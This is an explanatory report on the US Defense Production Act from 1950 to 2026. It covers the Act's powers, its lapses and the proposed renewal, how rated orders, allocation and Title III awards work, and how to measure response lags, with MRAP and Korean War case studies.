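# The Defense Production Act: how it has been used and how quickly it produced goods, 1950 to 2026

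## What the Act allows and how to time its use

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, control who receives scarce goods, and pay firms to build capacity they would not build on their own. Presidents have used it for missiles and bombers, and also for vaccines, natural gas and baby formula. The wait between an order under the Act and finished goods depends a good deal on which power an official uses. Estimates of the wait depend just as much on which start and end dates people choose.

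### Origins and titles

After war broke out in Korea in June 1950, President Harry Truman asked Congress for the means to supply an army quickly without stripping the civilian economy. Most controls from the Second World War had lapsed after 1945. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a history from the research arm of the US Congress, traces the new law to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which had let the executive branch direct industry for the war against Germany and Japan. The DPA became law on 8 September 1950 with seven parts, called titles.

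| Title | Power granted in 1950 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority for defense orders; allocation of scarce goods | In force |
| II | Requisition of property | Ended 30 June 1953 |
| III | Expansion of productive capacity | In force |
| IV | Price and wage controls | Ended 30 April 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Ended 30 April 1953 |
| VI | Control of consumer and real estate credit | Ended 30 June 1953 |
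| VII | General provisions | In force |

The officials who ran the Korean War mobilization could fix wages, seize materials and restrict home loans to free up steel and labor. The Act has not allowed this since 1953, so the output of the early 1950s is an imperfect guide to what the present law can achieve.

Title I lets the president require a firm to accept a government order and fill it before other work. Such a contract carries a priority rating and is called a "rated order". Most rated orders are routine, because the Department of Defense includes a rating in virtually every eligible contract as a standard clause. In a typical case, a parts supplier sees a short code on a Pentagon purchase order and moves the job ahead of others. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, cites a count by Congress's auditors of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between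 fiscal years 2018 and 2024. Title I also covers allocation orders, which determine who may receive a scarce material, service or facility. It does not cover employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to assign engineers or welders to a plant.

Title III funds production capacity. The government can lend, guarantee loans, buy output, promise to buy future output, subsidize production or install machinery in a private factory. In June 2023, for instance, the Department of Defense made a $45.5 million agreement with Arconic Corporation to raise production of the high-purity aluminum used in missiles and munitions. The money can go only to firms in the United States and Canada and, in some circumstances, Britain and Australia.

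Title VII contains the definitions and the expiry clause, and it also grants some powers. Officials can compel firms to answer surveys about their capacity. They can also approve "voluntary agreements", which give competitors who cooperate under them a legal defense against antitrust suits. Every year, shipping companies join one such agreement, the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, and plan with the military how they would carry its cargo in a mobilization.

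The main difference in speed is between Titles I and III. A Title I priority rating works for goods that a factory already makes or could make with its existing machines. The goods funded by a Title III award often can't be made until a factory is built.

### Who holds the powers, and what counts as national defense

The Act gives nearly all of these powers to the president, who rarely exercises them personally. Executive Order 13603, issued in March 2012, divides the Title I power among six cabinet secretaries by type of good: food and farm equipment to Agriculture, all forms of energy to Energy, health resources to Health and Human Services, civil transport to Transportation, water to Defense, and everything else to Commerce. Most of what the armed forces buy falls under Commerce, so the Pentagon rates its orders with authority delegated by Commerce. The Secretary of Defense, Energy or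 Homeland Security must first find in writing that a program promotes the national defense. Agencies can then rate orders for that program without going back to the White House each time.

The 2012 order also delegated Title III powers widely, but Congress has since decided that only the president can make the main finding required for purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. This finding, known as a presidential determination, is that domestic industry falls short on an essential good. A subsidy therefore normally starts with the president, whereas a contracting officer can start a rated order.

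Coordination among the agencies has been limited. A 2009 law set up a Defense Production Act Committee and required the president to appoint its executive director. No president ever appointed one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and Congress dropped the requirement in 2014.

Every major power in the Act depends on the definition of "national defense", which has broadened since 1950. It originally covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned" with defense. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists the main additions: emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security and infrastructure aid to foreign nations in 2009. The current definition also includes energy production,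 stockpiling and space.

In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow argues that this growth has turned a tool of war mobilization into a general way for both parties to subsidize favored industries. Recent practice partly supports this view. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes DPA money going to a pipeline that would carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. The wide definition probably also saves time, because officials seldom have to argue over whether a good qualifies.

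### Expiry and lapses

Most of the Act's powers expire on a date set in Section 717 unless Congress extends them. Congress had extended them 53 times by 2023, sometimes for five years and sometimes for a few days, and often after they had expired. The longest gap ran from 20 October 1990 to 17 August 1991 and spanned the Gulf War. Congress backdated that renewal to the day of expiry, so in law the powers never stopped, but a contracting officer in January 1991 could not rely on a renewal that had not yet passed. Neenan and Nicastro's chronology shows other long gaps in the same decade, from 1 March to 28 October 1992 and from 30 September to 18 December 1995.

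The most recent lapse began on 30 September 2025, when an extension enacted seven years earlier expired. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that a stopgap spending law, Public Law 119-37 (2025), revived the powers on 12 November and extended them to 30 January 2026, and that the annual defense authorization act, passed in December 2025, extended them again to 30 September 2026.

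Press accounts alone make it easy to misread what happened on that day. Congress passed another stopgap in good time. The Senate approved it by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September, and the president signed it the next day. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith 2026) lists the authorities that the stopgap extended, including two cybersecurity laws, a technology fund and the highway programs, but not the DPA. Yet in late October the administration announced that it would use the Act to raise gasoline and diesel output, as CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Taken alone, these accounts seem to show the administration using an expired law.

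The DPA's powers did not lapse in the autumn of 2026, so the October announcement fell within the authorized period. The Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September prints the Senate's version of the statute, which the House accepted unchanged. Its section 2004 changes the date in section 717(a) of the DPA from "September 30, 2026" to "December 11, 2026".

The Act's powers expire on 11 December 2026, the same day as the government's funding. On 30 November, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had not yet passed another stopgap. The White House had reportedly suggested one lasting until 31 March, and some Democrats wanted a shorter one. A new stopgap will extend the DPA only if Congress again includes a clause to do so. The September law put the extension in a separate division from the funding, and funding the agencies did not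 by itself extend the Act.

The same stopgap also bars the Department of Defense from using the funds it provides to start production of an item that had no production funding in fiscal 2026 or earlier, or to raise production rates above those that 2026 funds sustained. An official may therefore have legal authority to rate an order but no money to place it.

A lapse does less damage than the word suggests, at least at first. Section 717(c) protects the carrying out of any contract, guarantee or commitment that the government entered into before the end date, so suppliers go on filling existing rated orders and the Treasury goes on paying under existing Title III awards. Four sections never expire:

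- section 104, which bars wage and price controls without Congress's consent and limits compelled work on chemical and biological weapons;
- section 707, which shields a firm from damages when it delays one customer to obey a rated order for another;
- section 708, on voluntary agreements;
- section 721, on the review of foreign takeovers.

The power to demand information from firms survives for two years after the rest.

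A lapse in the Act stops new business. During the 2025 lapse, Haynes Boone advised clients that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. The firm thought agencies could arguably still place rated orders under umbrella contracts that already carried a rating, since this would carry out an earlier obligation. New Title III commitments must also wait. A short lapse therefore delays new contracts much more than upcoming deliveries, and its effect on output may appear only months later.

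### The bill to renew it

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026. The House Committee on Financial Services, which has jurisdiction because the 1950 Act also controlled credit and prices, approved it 41 to 0 on 15 April. No companion bill had appeared in the Senate by mid-August. The DPA could also be renewed through the annual defense bill, as it was in 2018 and December 2025. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would attach a rewrite of the DPA to this year's bill. The House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's tracker, *FY2027 NDAA*, which showed no Senate vote.

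H.R. 7688 would extend the powers to 30 September 2031. Some of its other changes could speed up use of the Act, while others could slow it. Title I priorities would require a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Today the president need only judge them necessary or appropriate for national defense. Read literally, the new requirement could affect the Pentagon's everyday ratings, although a president can declare a national emergency alone.

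The bill would have a member of the Defense Production Act Committee, rather than the president, make the finding that Title III requires. Actions under section 303, the part of Title III that covers purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies, now need an act of Congress if they exceed $50 million for a single shortfall. The bill would instead require written notice to the congressional committees above $100 million. It would also let the DPA Fund, which pays for Title III, carry over up to $2 billion of uncommitted money from year to year instead of $750 million. These changes should make it faster to award contracts, but the bill would also abolish the waiver that lets presidents skip the findings and the congressional steps in an emergency, which they have come to rely on.

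The government would not be able to use the Act to acquire shares if this left it owning 15 percent or more of a company. A subsidy would run for one year, with renewals of up to 180 days. Grants and purchase commitments for critical minerals could go to firms in NATO countries and other major allies. The definition of "national defense" would expressly include public health emergencies.

### Five dates and three lags

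To time any use of the Act, an analyst needs five dates: when the shortage became clear, when an official invoked the Act, when the government signed a contract, when the first usable unit arrived, and when the supplier reached full volume. The analyst can then calculate three lags, from the invocation to each of the last three dates.

- The **contract lag** runs to the signed contract or award.
- The **first-delivery lag** runs to the first usable unit delivered.
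- The **volume lag** runs to the ordered quantity or, where the government has paid for a plant, to the planned rate of output.

All three exclude the wait between the shortage and the invocation. That wait can be long, and it affects the people who depend on the goods, but it measures how fast politicians and officials decide. The date of the shortage is also the least certain of the five dates. A dated stock count, or a request that an agency could not fill, is better evidence for it than later recollections.

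The date of invocation is often an unreliable starting point for timing the Act's use. On 11 June 2026 President Donald Trump told the Secretary of Defense in a memorandum that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The Jerusalem Post, in *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, correctly reported this as an invocation. But the wording matches the finding that Title VII requires before officials consult competing firms about a voluntary agreement, and such a finding doesn't order any goods. Two executive orders of March 2020 didn't order any either. One delegated Title I powers over medical goods to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the other delegated Title III powers to that secretary and the Secretary of Homeland Security. At the other extreme, a routine Pentagon order carries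 its rating in the contract itself, so invocation and contract fall on the same day and the lag between them is always zero. Including millions of such orders in an average would make the Act look instantaneous.

Promised goods need a separate column from delivered goods. Award announcements tend to give a plant's planned capacity and opening year, and later accounts can easily report these figures as actual output. If goods have not yet been delivered, the entry for delivery time should be a minimum, such as "at least 30 months so far". Some awards promise no goods. In June 2023, for example, the Department of Defense agreed to pay Jervois Mining USA $15 million for feasibility studies on expanding cobalt extraction in Idaho. That agreement has a contract lag but no delivery time for goods, because the government bought only studies.

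The Defense Production Act Committee reports to Congress mainly on Title I, so dates for Title III have to come from scattered determinations, award notices and company filings. H.R. 7688 would require a dashboard of every agency action under the Act and a yearly analysis of how effective the Act's investments were.

The measured time to produce goods under the Act depends heavily on the choice of dates. Suppose hospitals run short of a device, the president invokes the Act eight weeks later, and the government orders 10,000 units.

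| Event | Weeks since shortage | Weeks since invocation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage becomes plain | 0 | – |
| President invokes the Act | 8 | 0 |
| Government signs the contract | 11 | 3 |
| First 50 units arrive | 14 | 6 |
| Contract date for all 10,000 units | 34 | 26 |
| Unit number 10,000 arrives | 60 | 52 |

The same order can have several correctly calculated response times, depending on which events mark the start and end. In a hypothetical order for hospital devices, a press officer could report three weeks, counting from the contract to the first crate. Counting from the invocation of the Act, the first delivery took six weeks and volume delivery took a year. A hospital director waited 60 weeks from the start of the shortage to the last unit. The contract's schedule gives six months, but only 3,000 devices had arrived by then.

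### What would have been made anyway

None of the lags shows what the Act achieved, because that requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the Act. Let *D(t)* be the number of units delivered by week *t*, and *D₀(t)* the number that would have been delivered by then without the Act. The Act's contribution by week *t* is *D(t)* − *D₀(t)*. It can also be measured in time, as the difference between the week a given quantity arrived and the week it would have arrived without the Act.

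Suppose the device maker in the example had foreseen the shortage and begun to expand before the president acted. Without the Act, it would have delivered 7,000 units to the government by week 60 and the last of the 10,000 in week 72. The Act's effect is then 3,000 more units by week 60, or completion of the full order 12 weeks sooner. Crediting the Act with all 10,000 units would overstate its effect more than threefold.

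Estimating how much a priority rating increased production also requires subtracting the units that would have gone to other buyers. If that was true of 2,000 of those 3,000 units, the rating only redirected them, and total output rose by 1,000. Redirecting them may be what the government wanted, since some buyers need a device more urgently than others.

Nobody observes *D₀*, and the available substitutes all have faults. A firm's expansion plans from before the order are good evidence, unless the firm made them because it expected the government to buy. Rival producers without a DPA contract are a natural comparison, but they face the same high prices and may be competing for the same parts. Title III is also difficult to assess because it supplies money and legal power together. If the same plant would have been built by the same day under an ordinary appropriation and contract, the result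 was due to the money rather than the legal power.

Before using section 303, the president must find that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply the capability in time without help, and that the proposed aid is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need. The emergency waiver lets a president skip this finding. President Joe Biden used the waiver in February 2023 for certain supply chains, and President Trump used it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In such cases there may be no official estimate of what industry would have done without aid, so analysts have to make their own.

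## How an order is carried out: priority, allocation and payment for capacity

A rated order is a purchase order with a few extra lines that change what the supplier may refuse, how soon it must answer and which orders it must fill first. The rules for most industrial goods are in Part 700 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, known as the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. The Department of Commerce runs this system, and four other departments run similar ones for the goods they oversee.

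### Placing a rated order

Five agencies may rate orders for industrial goods on Commerce's behalf: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the rest of the government. Commerce chose them because they buy such goods most often for approved programs, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). A private company may place a rated order only if it has received one or has special permission.

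Rated orders have two levels of priority, DO and DX. DO orders go ahead of unrated work, and DX orders go ahead of both. Orders with the same rating rank equally. Few programs hold a DX rating. In a dispute, Commerce can issue a directive that outranks even a DX order.

A valid rated order needs four things:

- a rating with a program symbol, such as DO-A1 for military aircraft or DX-A2 for missiles and space;
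- a delivery date;
- the signature of someone with authority to sign rated orders;
- a sentence stating that this is a rated order for national defense and that the supplier must follow the regulation.

"Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as delivery dates on a rated order. The date matters because a supplier has to postpone other work only if it would otherwise deliver late. Many agencies buy through umbrella contracts that set terms but no dates, so the rating takes effect when a dated purchase order reaches the supplier. An analyst who measures delivery time from the umbrella contract will overstate the supplier's delay.

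### What the supplier must do

The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order. The agency can demand an answer within as little as six hours if a disaster has occurred, or 12 hours if one is imminent. The supplier can't charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, and the government can't use the rating to get a discount.

A supplier must turn down a delivery date that it cannot meet, and must then offer the earliest date it can. A full book of private orders is no excuse for a later date. Earlier rated orders of the same or higher rank are a valid one, and so are the physical limits of the plant. The supplier may also reject the order outright on any of these grounds:

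- the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- it does not sell the item or perform the service;
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no outside orders for two years;
- the buyer is another company that makes the item itself;
- filling the order would break another rule or order under the Act.

Commerce can override these exemptions. But because a firm can refuse to supply an item it doesn't sell, a rating is an awkward way to push a manufacturer into a new line of business. An official who wants a car company to make medical devices will probably need a negotiated contract as well.

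A supplier that accepts a rated order must use the same rating when it buys the parts and services needed to fill it. If a firm receives a DO-A3 order for a navigation system, it must put DO-A3 on its order for the semiconductors, and the semiconductor maker must do the same with its own suppliers. Firms may omit the rating on purchases below $125,000 or half of a federal purchasing threshold, whichever is higher, if they can get the goods on time without it.

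Orders can take weeks to pass down this chain. If a product has four tiers of suppliers, and each takes the full 15 working days allowed to accept before it orders from the next, the government would wait 12 weeks for the last acceptance, or eight weeks with a DX rating. Most firms presumably answer faster, but an agency in a hurry has good reason to call the lower-tier suppliers itself.

Ratings also sometimes fail to reach suppliers. In *Defense Production Act*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, Russell (2025) told a House subcommittee that companies with rated orders from the Pentagon and the health department did not always understand their duty to pass the rating on, and neither did some of the government's own program offices. A parts maker that never sees the rating has no reason to put the job first, so a prime contractor with the highest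 priority rating can still wait behind commercial customers for a part such as a valve.

GAO did not measure how often this happens. Its count of more than 2.5 million ratings is also imprecise, because nearly all were for military goods and services, and Pentagon officials gave GAO only a rough estimate based on the number of prime contracts they awarded each year. The Department of Homeland Security placed about 1,500, nearly half of them for disaster recovery supplies. The total does not show how many orders would have arrived late without a rating.

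### Other customers, penalties and the liability shield

A supplier reschedules other customers' orders only as far as it must to meet a rated order's delivery date, though this may mean handing over goods it had finished, or nearly finished, for someone else. Suppose it holds a DO order due on 3 June and receives a DX order due on 15 July. If it can meet both dates, it changes nothing. If it can't, the DX order goes first. When two rated orders of equal rank conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first or, if the dates match, the one received first. A supplier that cannot resolve a conflict can ask Commerce for "special priorities assistance", in which officials reschedule work or find another source.

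The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* makes willful violation a crime and also lets the government ask a court for an injunction. An older version of the clause gave the Act's maximum penalty as a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. That fine is small compared with most defense contracts, so a large manufacturer would worry more about an injunction or losing the Pentagon as a customer.

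The Act protects contractors from claims by customers whose deliveries were delayed, even if a court later finds the order that caused the delay invalid. Neenan and Nicastro note that this protection does not give a contractor blanket immunity when its product injures third parties, and that the government does not automatically reimburse a contractor that has to pay such claims. The Supreme Court addressed reimbursement in *Hercules v. United States* (1996).

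### Why a rating adds no capacity

Suppose a factory makes 100 pumps a month and has 600 on order from private customers when the government orders 200. Without a rating, the factory would fill the government's order in months seven and eight. With a rating and a suitable delivery date, it would fill that order in months one and two, but it would still make only 100 pumps a month, so every private customer would wait two months longer.

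If the government instead ordered 1,200 units, the factory would finish in month 18 without a rating and in month 12 with one. No rating could shorten this to less than 12 months, because the factory would already be working only on that order. To finish in six months, it would have to double its output, which would take more machines, workers and parts.

A rating can raise the output of a finished good when the bottleneck is a part that other industries also buy. If truck makers and armored-vehicle makers compete for the same axles, rating the armored-vehicle makers' axle orders leads to more armored vehicles and fewer trucks. A rating has less effect as more orders carry one. In a plant that works only for the Pentagon, nearly every order carries a DO rating, so the plant schedules orders by delivery date.

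The regulation also bars a supplier from using a rating to buy production equipment, or most items for enlarging its plant, without specific authority from Commerce or one of the five agencies. The supplier also may not use a rating to stock up before a rated order arrives or to get goods earlier than it needs them. These limits keep firms from using government priority to build up their own businesses, but a firm preparing for a surge must therefore start with ordinary commercial purchases unless it obtains permission.

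### Allocation

Commerce can allocate when ratings would not be enough or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the civilian economy. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* provides for three kinds of order. A set-aside requires a firm to reserve capacity or material for future rated orders. A directive requires a firm to do something or stop doing it, such as diverting a material from one use to another. An allotment caps the amount of a material that anyone may use for a particular purpose. During the Korean War, the government used allotments to run much of the metals economy under the Controlled Materials Plan.

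Allocation requires more paperwork than a rating. Commerce must first write a plan that identifies the sources, quantities or percentages, dates and expected effect on civilian buyers. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, Commerce also needs the president to approve a finding that the material is scarce and essential, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship to civilian buyers. Commerce may not ration goods at the retail level.

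The government has rarely used its allocation power in recent decades. Neenan and Nicastro wrote in 2023 that no president had taken an allocation action since the end of the Cold War, but they relied on a government report covering 2017. GAO counted one allocation action in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, an April 2020 order on scarce medical supplies. The allocation power also backs the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines commit aircraft for military use in a crisis and get preference for the Pentagon's peacetime business in return.

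The government used the power again in summer 2026. The White House's *Presidential Determination* (2026) of 30 July covered recoverable critical minerals, including scrap, industrial waste and old magnets. On 6 August Commerce published an order for two of these materials, tungsten scrap and "black mass" (the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries), according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). From 27 August sellers had to allocate all their monthly sales to American buyers, and exports needed special permission, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026). The order runs for a year.

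The order took effect 28 days after the president's finding, which is fast, though the count excludes any drafting done before the finding. Like a priority rating, the order redirects existing material from one set of buyers to another. It can keep battery scrap in the country, but refining that scrap still requires a plant that can do it.

### Paying for a plant

A Title III award first requires a formal finding. Section 303 aid needs a presidential determination, but an agency head with delegated authority can make the finding for loans and loan guarantees. Either way, officials must document the shortage and explain why private investors will not address it. Most of the delay at this stage comes from staff work and waiting for a senior official's attention.

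The administration must then notify the banking committees of Congress in writing of the shortfall. Above $50 million, section 303 aid requires an act of Congress, which could easily take longer than building a small plant. Loans and guarantees above that limit need only a further written notice. Several small awards for one shortfall can together reach the limit.

Presidents often use the emergency waiver to skip what would otherwise be the slowest step in Washington, and one sentence in a determination can be enough to do so. The Congressional Research Service gives two grounds for the waiver: a national emergency, or a finding that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense.

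The award also needs money. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal 2020, $10 billion of it in one pandemic relief law. The Department of Defense has requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, including $5.6 billion for missile and munitions production, but it cannot spend that money until Congress appropriates it.

Once the agency has a finding and funds, it asks for proposals, picks a firm and negotiates. Negotiation is usually the slow part, because the two sides have to agree on a price or subsidy, milestones for payment, who owns the equipment, what happens if the market collapses and how to divide the cost. After some 30 years of these awards, the Pentagon requires firms to put in their own money where practical, because it has found that this makes success more likely. A firm may need months to borrow its share, but an agency that pays for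 everything loses a useful test of whether the project makes sense.

Construction comes next, and for a new plant it is generally the longest step. The firm needs a site, permits, power, specialized machines and people who can run them. A Title III award does not give the firm priority for machine tools unless it also has rating authority. Because the regulation restricts ratings on production equipment, the firm's sponsor should request that authority when it makes the award rather than wait until the machines are late.

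After a plant is finished, its operator still has to qualify the product. The military will not use a new alloy or propellant in a missile until samples have passed its tests, and if a batch fails, engineers may have to change the production process. A plant may therefore start production long before customers can use its output.

GAO's figures give a rough idea of how quickly Title III investments are completed. The Departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services made 222 such investments in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, worth about $3.2 billion, or $14 million each on average. By November 2024 they had completed 85. Nearly two-thirds of the completed investments with a known outcome had sustained existing capacity, such as a shipbuilder's during the pandemic. The average duration of completed projects would therefore underestimate the time needed to build a new plant.

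The state of the factory is the best guide to the choice of tool.

| Situation | Tool to try first | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| The good is in production, but others are buying it | Priority rating | The supplier's reply and the normal production time |
| The good is in production, but many defense users need the same scarce input | Allocation | Drafting the plan and getting the president's approval, if required |
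| A firm could make the good after retooling | Funded orders, with ratings on parts and special authority to rate tooling | Delivery of tools, training and testing |
| No plant exists, or existing plants are far too small | Title III purchase commitment, subsidy or loan | Construction and qualification |

Many cases need more than one of these tools. A priority rating on the final product does little if the shortage is in a component three tiers down the supply chain, and a subsidy for a new component plant won't relieve the shortage this year.

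### Armored vehicles in 2007 and 2008

The purchase of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) vehicles is a good example because GAO published monthly output figures. An MRAP is an armored truck with a raised, V-shaped underside that deflects the blast of a buried bomb. Marine commanders asked for better-protected vehicles in February 2005. The Marine Corps first responded with extra armor for its existing Humvees and didn't sign contracts with nine MRAP makers until January 2007.

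Three defense officials told the House Armed Services Committee that American industry could build fewer than ten MRAPs a month at the end of 2006 (Young, Greenwalt and Hoover 2007). Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicle the Pentagon's top purchasing priority in May 2007 and approved a DX rating on 1 June. The monthly figures below come from GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). The running totals include 77 vehicles from before May.

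| Month | Planned | Delivered | Total to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2007 | 74 | 64 | 141 |
| June | 90 | 72 | 213 |
| July | 154 | 161 | 374 |
| August | 199 | 183 | 557 |
| September | 269 | 314 | 871 |
| October | 418 | 453 | 1,324 |
| November | 929 | 842 | 2,166 |
| December | 1,076 | 1,189 | 3,355 |
| January 2008 | 1,265 | 929 | 4,284 |
| February | 1,293 | 1,428 | 5,712 |
| March | 1,097 | 1,285 | 6,997 |
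| April | 1,100 | 1,042 | 8,039 |
| May | 1,068 | 1,082 | 9,121 |

The first contracts and the first vehicles both came before the rating, so the volume lag is more useful here than the contract lag or first-delivery lag. Output passed 1,000 vehicles a month in December 2007, six months after the DX rating. In July 2007 the Pentagon had hoped for about 1,300 in December, a rate the makers first exceeded in February 2008. In March 2008, between nine and ten months after the rating and more than three years after the commanders' request, total deliveries passed 6,415, the number the Pentagon had planned in July 2007 to have on order.

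The Pentagon's forecasts suggest that funding and the makers' plans to expand, rather than the DX rating, drove the increase from 72 vehicles a month to 1,189 in half a year. At the end of June, with the rating already approved, officials expected 2,400 vehicles by 31 December. In mid-July they asked Congress for permission to move nearly $1.2 billion into the program and buy 2,650 more, and they raised the forecast to 3,900, as John Young, who led the MRAP task force, explained in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with John Young* (2007). The money on offer and the makers' plans had changed in those weeks, while the rating had stayed the same. Deliveries by the end of the year reached 3,355, which was short of the new forecast but almost 1,000 above the old one.

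The MRAP makers needed firm orders before they could expand. *Military running behind on MRAP goals* (Stars and Stripes, 2007) reports that one maker built 100 vehicles in July and expected to reach 300 a month by January, but an executive said it couldn't plan beyond that without knowing how many parts to order from subcontractors. BAE Systems had an order for only 90 vehicles when it began buying steel, Kevlar and axles for further orders it hoped to receive. Officials from four of the makers told GAO that together they had invested a substantial amount of their own capital. Under the present regulation, a supplier that buys ahead like this can't put priority ratings on the purchases without special permission, so the early buying depended more on confidence in Congress than on the Act.

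Tires are the clearest example of a rating's limits, because putting military orders first could not have produced enough of them. In July 2007 manufacturers could make fewer than 1,000 tires a month for vehicles of this class. At four tires per vehicle, that would equip fewer than 250 MRAPs a month, even if every other customer got nothing. The Pentagon needed at least 6,000 tires a month by December. It added Goodyear as a second source to Michelin, both firms added molds, and officials expected capacity of about 17,000 tires a month in January 2008.

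American mills produced about eight million tons of steel a month, but MRAPs needed armor plate and a thin, heat-treated steel that few mills could make. When the program began, eligible domestic mills could supply about 8,400 tons of these a month, but total military demand was about 21,000. By November 2007 the Pentagon had access to 20,900 tons. It did this by relaxing some specifications, committing nearly $200 million to specialty steel, encouraging mills to invest and waiving rules that required domestic metal.

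The DX rating probably did help MRAP manufacturers get steel. Makers of other armored vehicles also held rated orders, but the higher rating put MRAPs ahead of them when steel plate was short. A Pentagon task force used special priorities assistance to manage the conflicts, and Young and his colleagues acknowledged that shortages affected other defense programs. GAO also concluded that the program's top-priority status helped contractors respond faster, but it did not estimate how many vehicles arrived sooner as a result. The rating could not guarantee parts. In January 2008, seven months after Gates approved the rating, parts shortages at two main suppliers held deliveries to 929 vehicles against a plan of 1,265. The two suppliers caught up over the next two months.

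The Pentagon also saved time by overlapping steps it usually takes one after another. It ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began. As a result, the makers had to correct faults in vehicles already delivered, and the government bought more than 100 vehicles from two firms and never sent them to the field.

The government had to install radios, jammers and other equipment in each delivered MRAP before it was ready for use, and did this at a naval center in Charleston, South Carolina. The first ten vehicles there waited an average of almost 14 days for work to begin and took another 14 to finish. By March 2008 the whole process took less than ten days. Shipping added time too. By early November 2007, when the makers had delivered more than 1,300 vehicles, about 563 had reached troops in the field.

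## The Korean War: rationing metals and paying for new plants

During the Korean War, officials had to find metal for nearly everything the armed forces bought, whereas the MRAP program needed steel and tires for one class of vehicle. Officials also helped pay for new mines, smelters and factories. Military deliveries in the first half of 1952 were about five times those in the second half of 1950, but several of the main production goals were not due until after the armistice of July 1953.

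### From the invasion to the first controls

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and President Truman signed the DPA about eleven weeks later, in September. He was then slow to use it. According to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history written for the Army War College, the early effort concentrated on wages and prices, and nobody had broad authority over production.

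That changed after China entered the war in late November. On 16 December Truman declared a national emergency and created the Office of Defense Mobilization to direct the whole program. Its head, Charles E. Wilson, had been president of General Electric and a mobilization official in World War II. He oversaw 19 agencies, including the National Production Authority, the part of the Commerce Department that controlled industrial metals.

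The National Production Authority had already begun issuing priorities for defense orders and limiting civilian use of scarce metals. Late in 1950 it cut non-defense use of copper by 15 percent for January and February and 20 percent for March, as TIME magazine reported at the time. It also cut civilian use of zinc by 20 percent and nickel by 35 percent for the quarter. Carmakers had no practical substitute for copper in radiators, so they expected to build 10 percent fewer cars.

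### Why ratings gave way to the Controlled Materials Plan

Priority ratings are much less useful when defense customers alone want more metal than the mills can make. If a mill can roll 100 tons of plate in a month and holds rated orders for 140 tons, the ratings do not show which 40 tons should wait. If mills fill the orders by delivery date, a tank factory may get all its steel but stand idle because the copper wire it needs went to another rated customer.

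*Resource Management* (Reed, Dickson and Hodge, 1984), a study of past mobilizations prepared for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, found that simple priority systems work while shortages are mild, but that severe shortages quickly overwhelm them and spread from one program to the next. The experience with copper in these years fits that finding. According to *Red gold* (Dorn, 2024), planners first tried to mobilize without a strict system of control, and when that failed, they had little choice but to adopt one.

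The Controlled Materials Plan, which covered steel, copper and aluminum, took effect on 1 July 1951, nearly ten months after the Act. It replaced what TIME called a "tangle of stopgap priorities". Officials revived the plan from the Second World War. The original divided the three metals each quarter among 14 "claimant agencies", including the War Department and the National Housing Agency, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943).

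The Plan worked from the top down:

1. Each claimant agency estimated how much of each metal its programs would need in a coming quarter.
2. Central planners added up the claims, compared them with the expected supply and cut them until they fit.
3. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors.
4. Each contractor kept what it needed and passed the rest of its allotment to its subcontractors.
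5. The firms used their allotments to order metal from the mills.

Suppose the planners expect a supply of 1,000 tons of copper in a quarter, and the agencies claim 1,400. The planners cut the Army's claim from 500 tons to 450 and make larger cuts elsewhere. The Army allots 90 tons to a tank maker, which keeps 60 and passes 30 to the firm that makes its wiring. That firm can now place a copper order that the mill should be able to fill, because total allotments do not exceed the supply. A system of ratings has no such limit, so agencies can rate more orders than the mills can fill.

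Small users needed a simpler way to get metals. Physics Today's *NPA Priority Aid for Labs* (1951) described an order that let a research laboratory certify its own needs each quarter, up to five tons of carbon steel, half a ton of alloy steel and 300 pounds of stainless steel.

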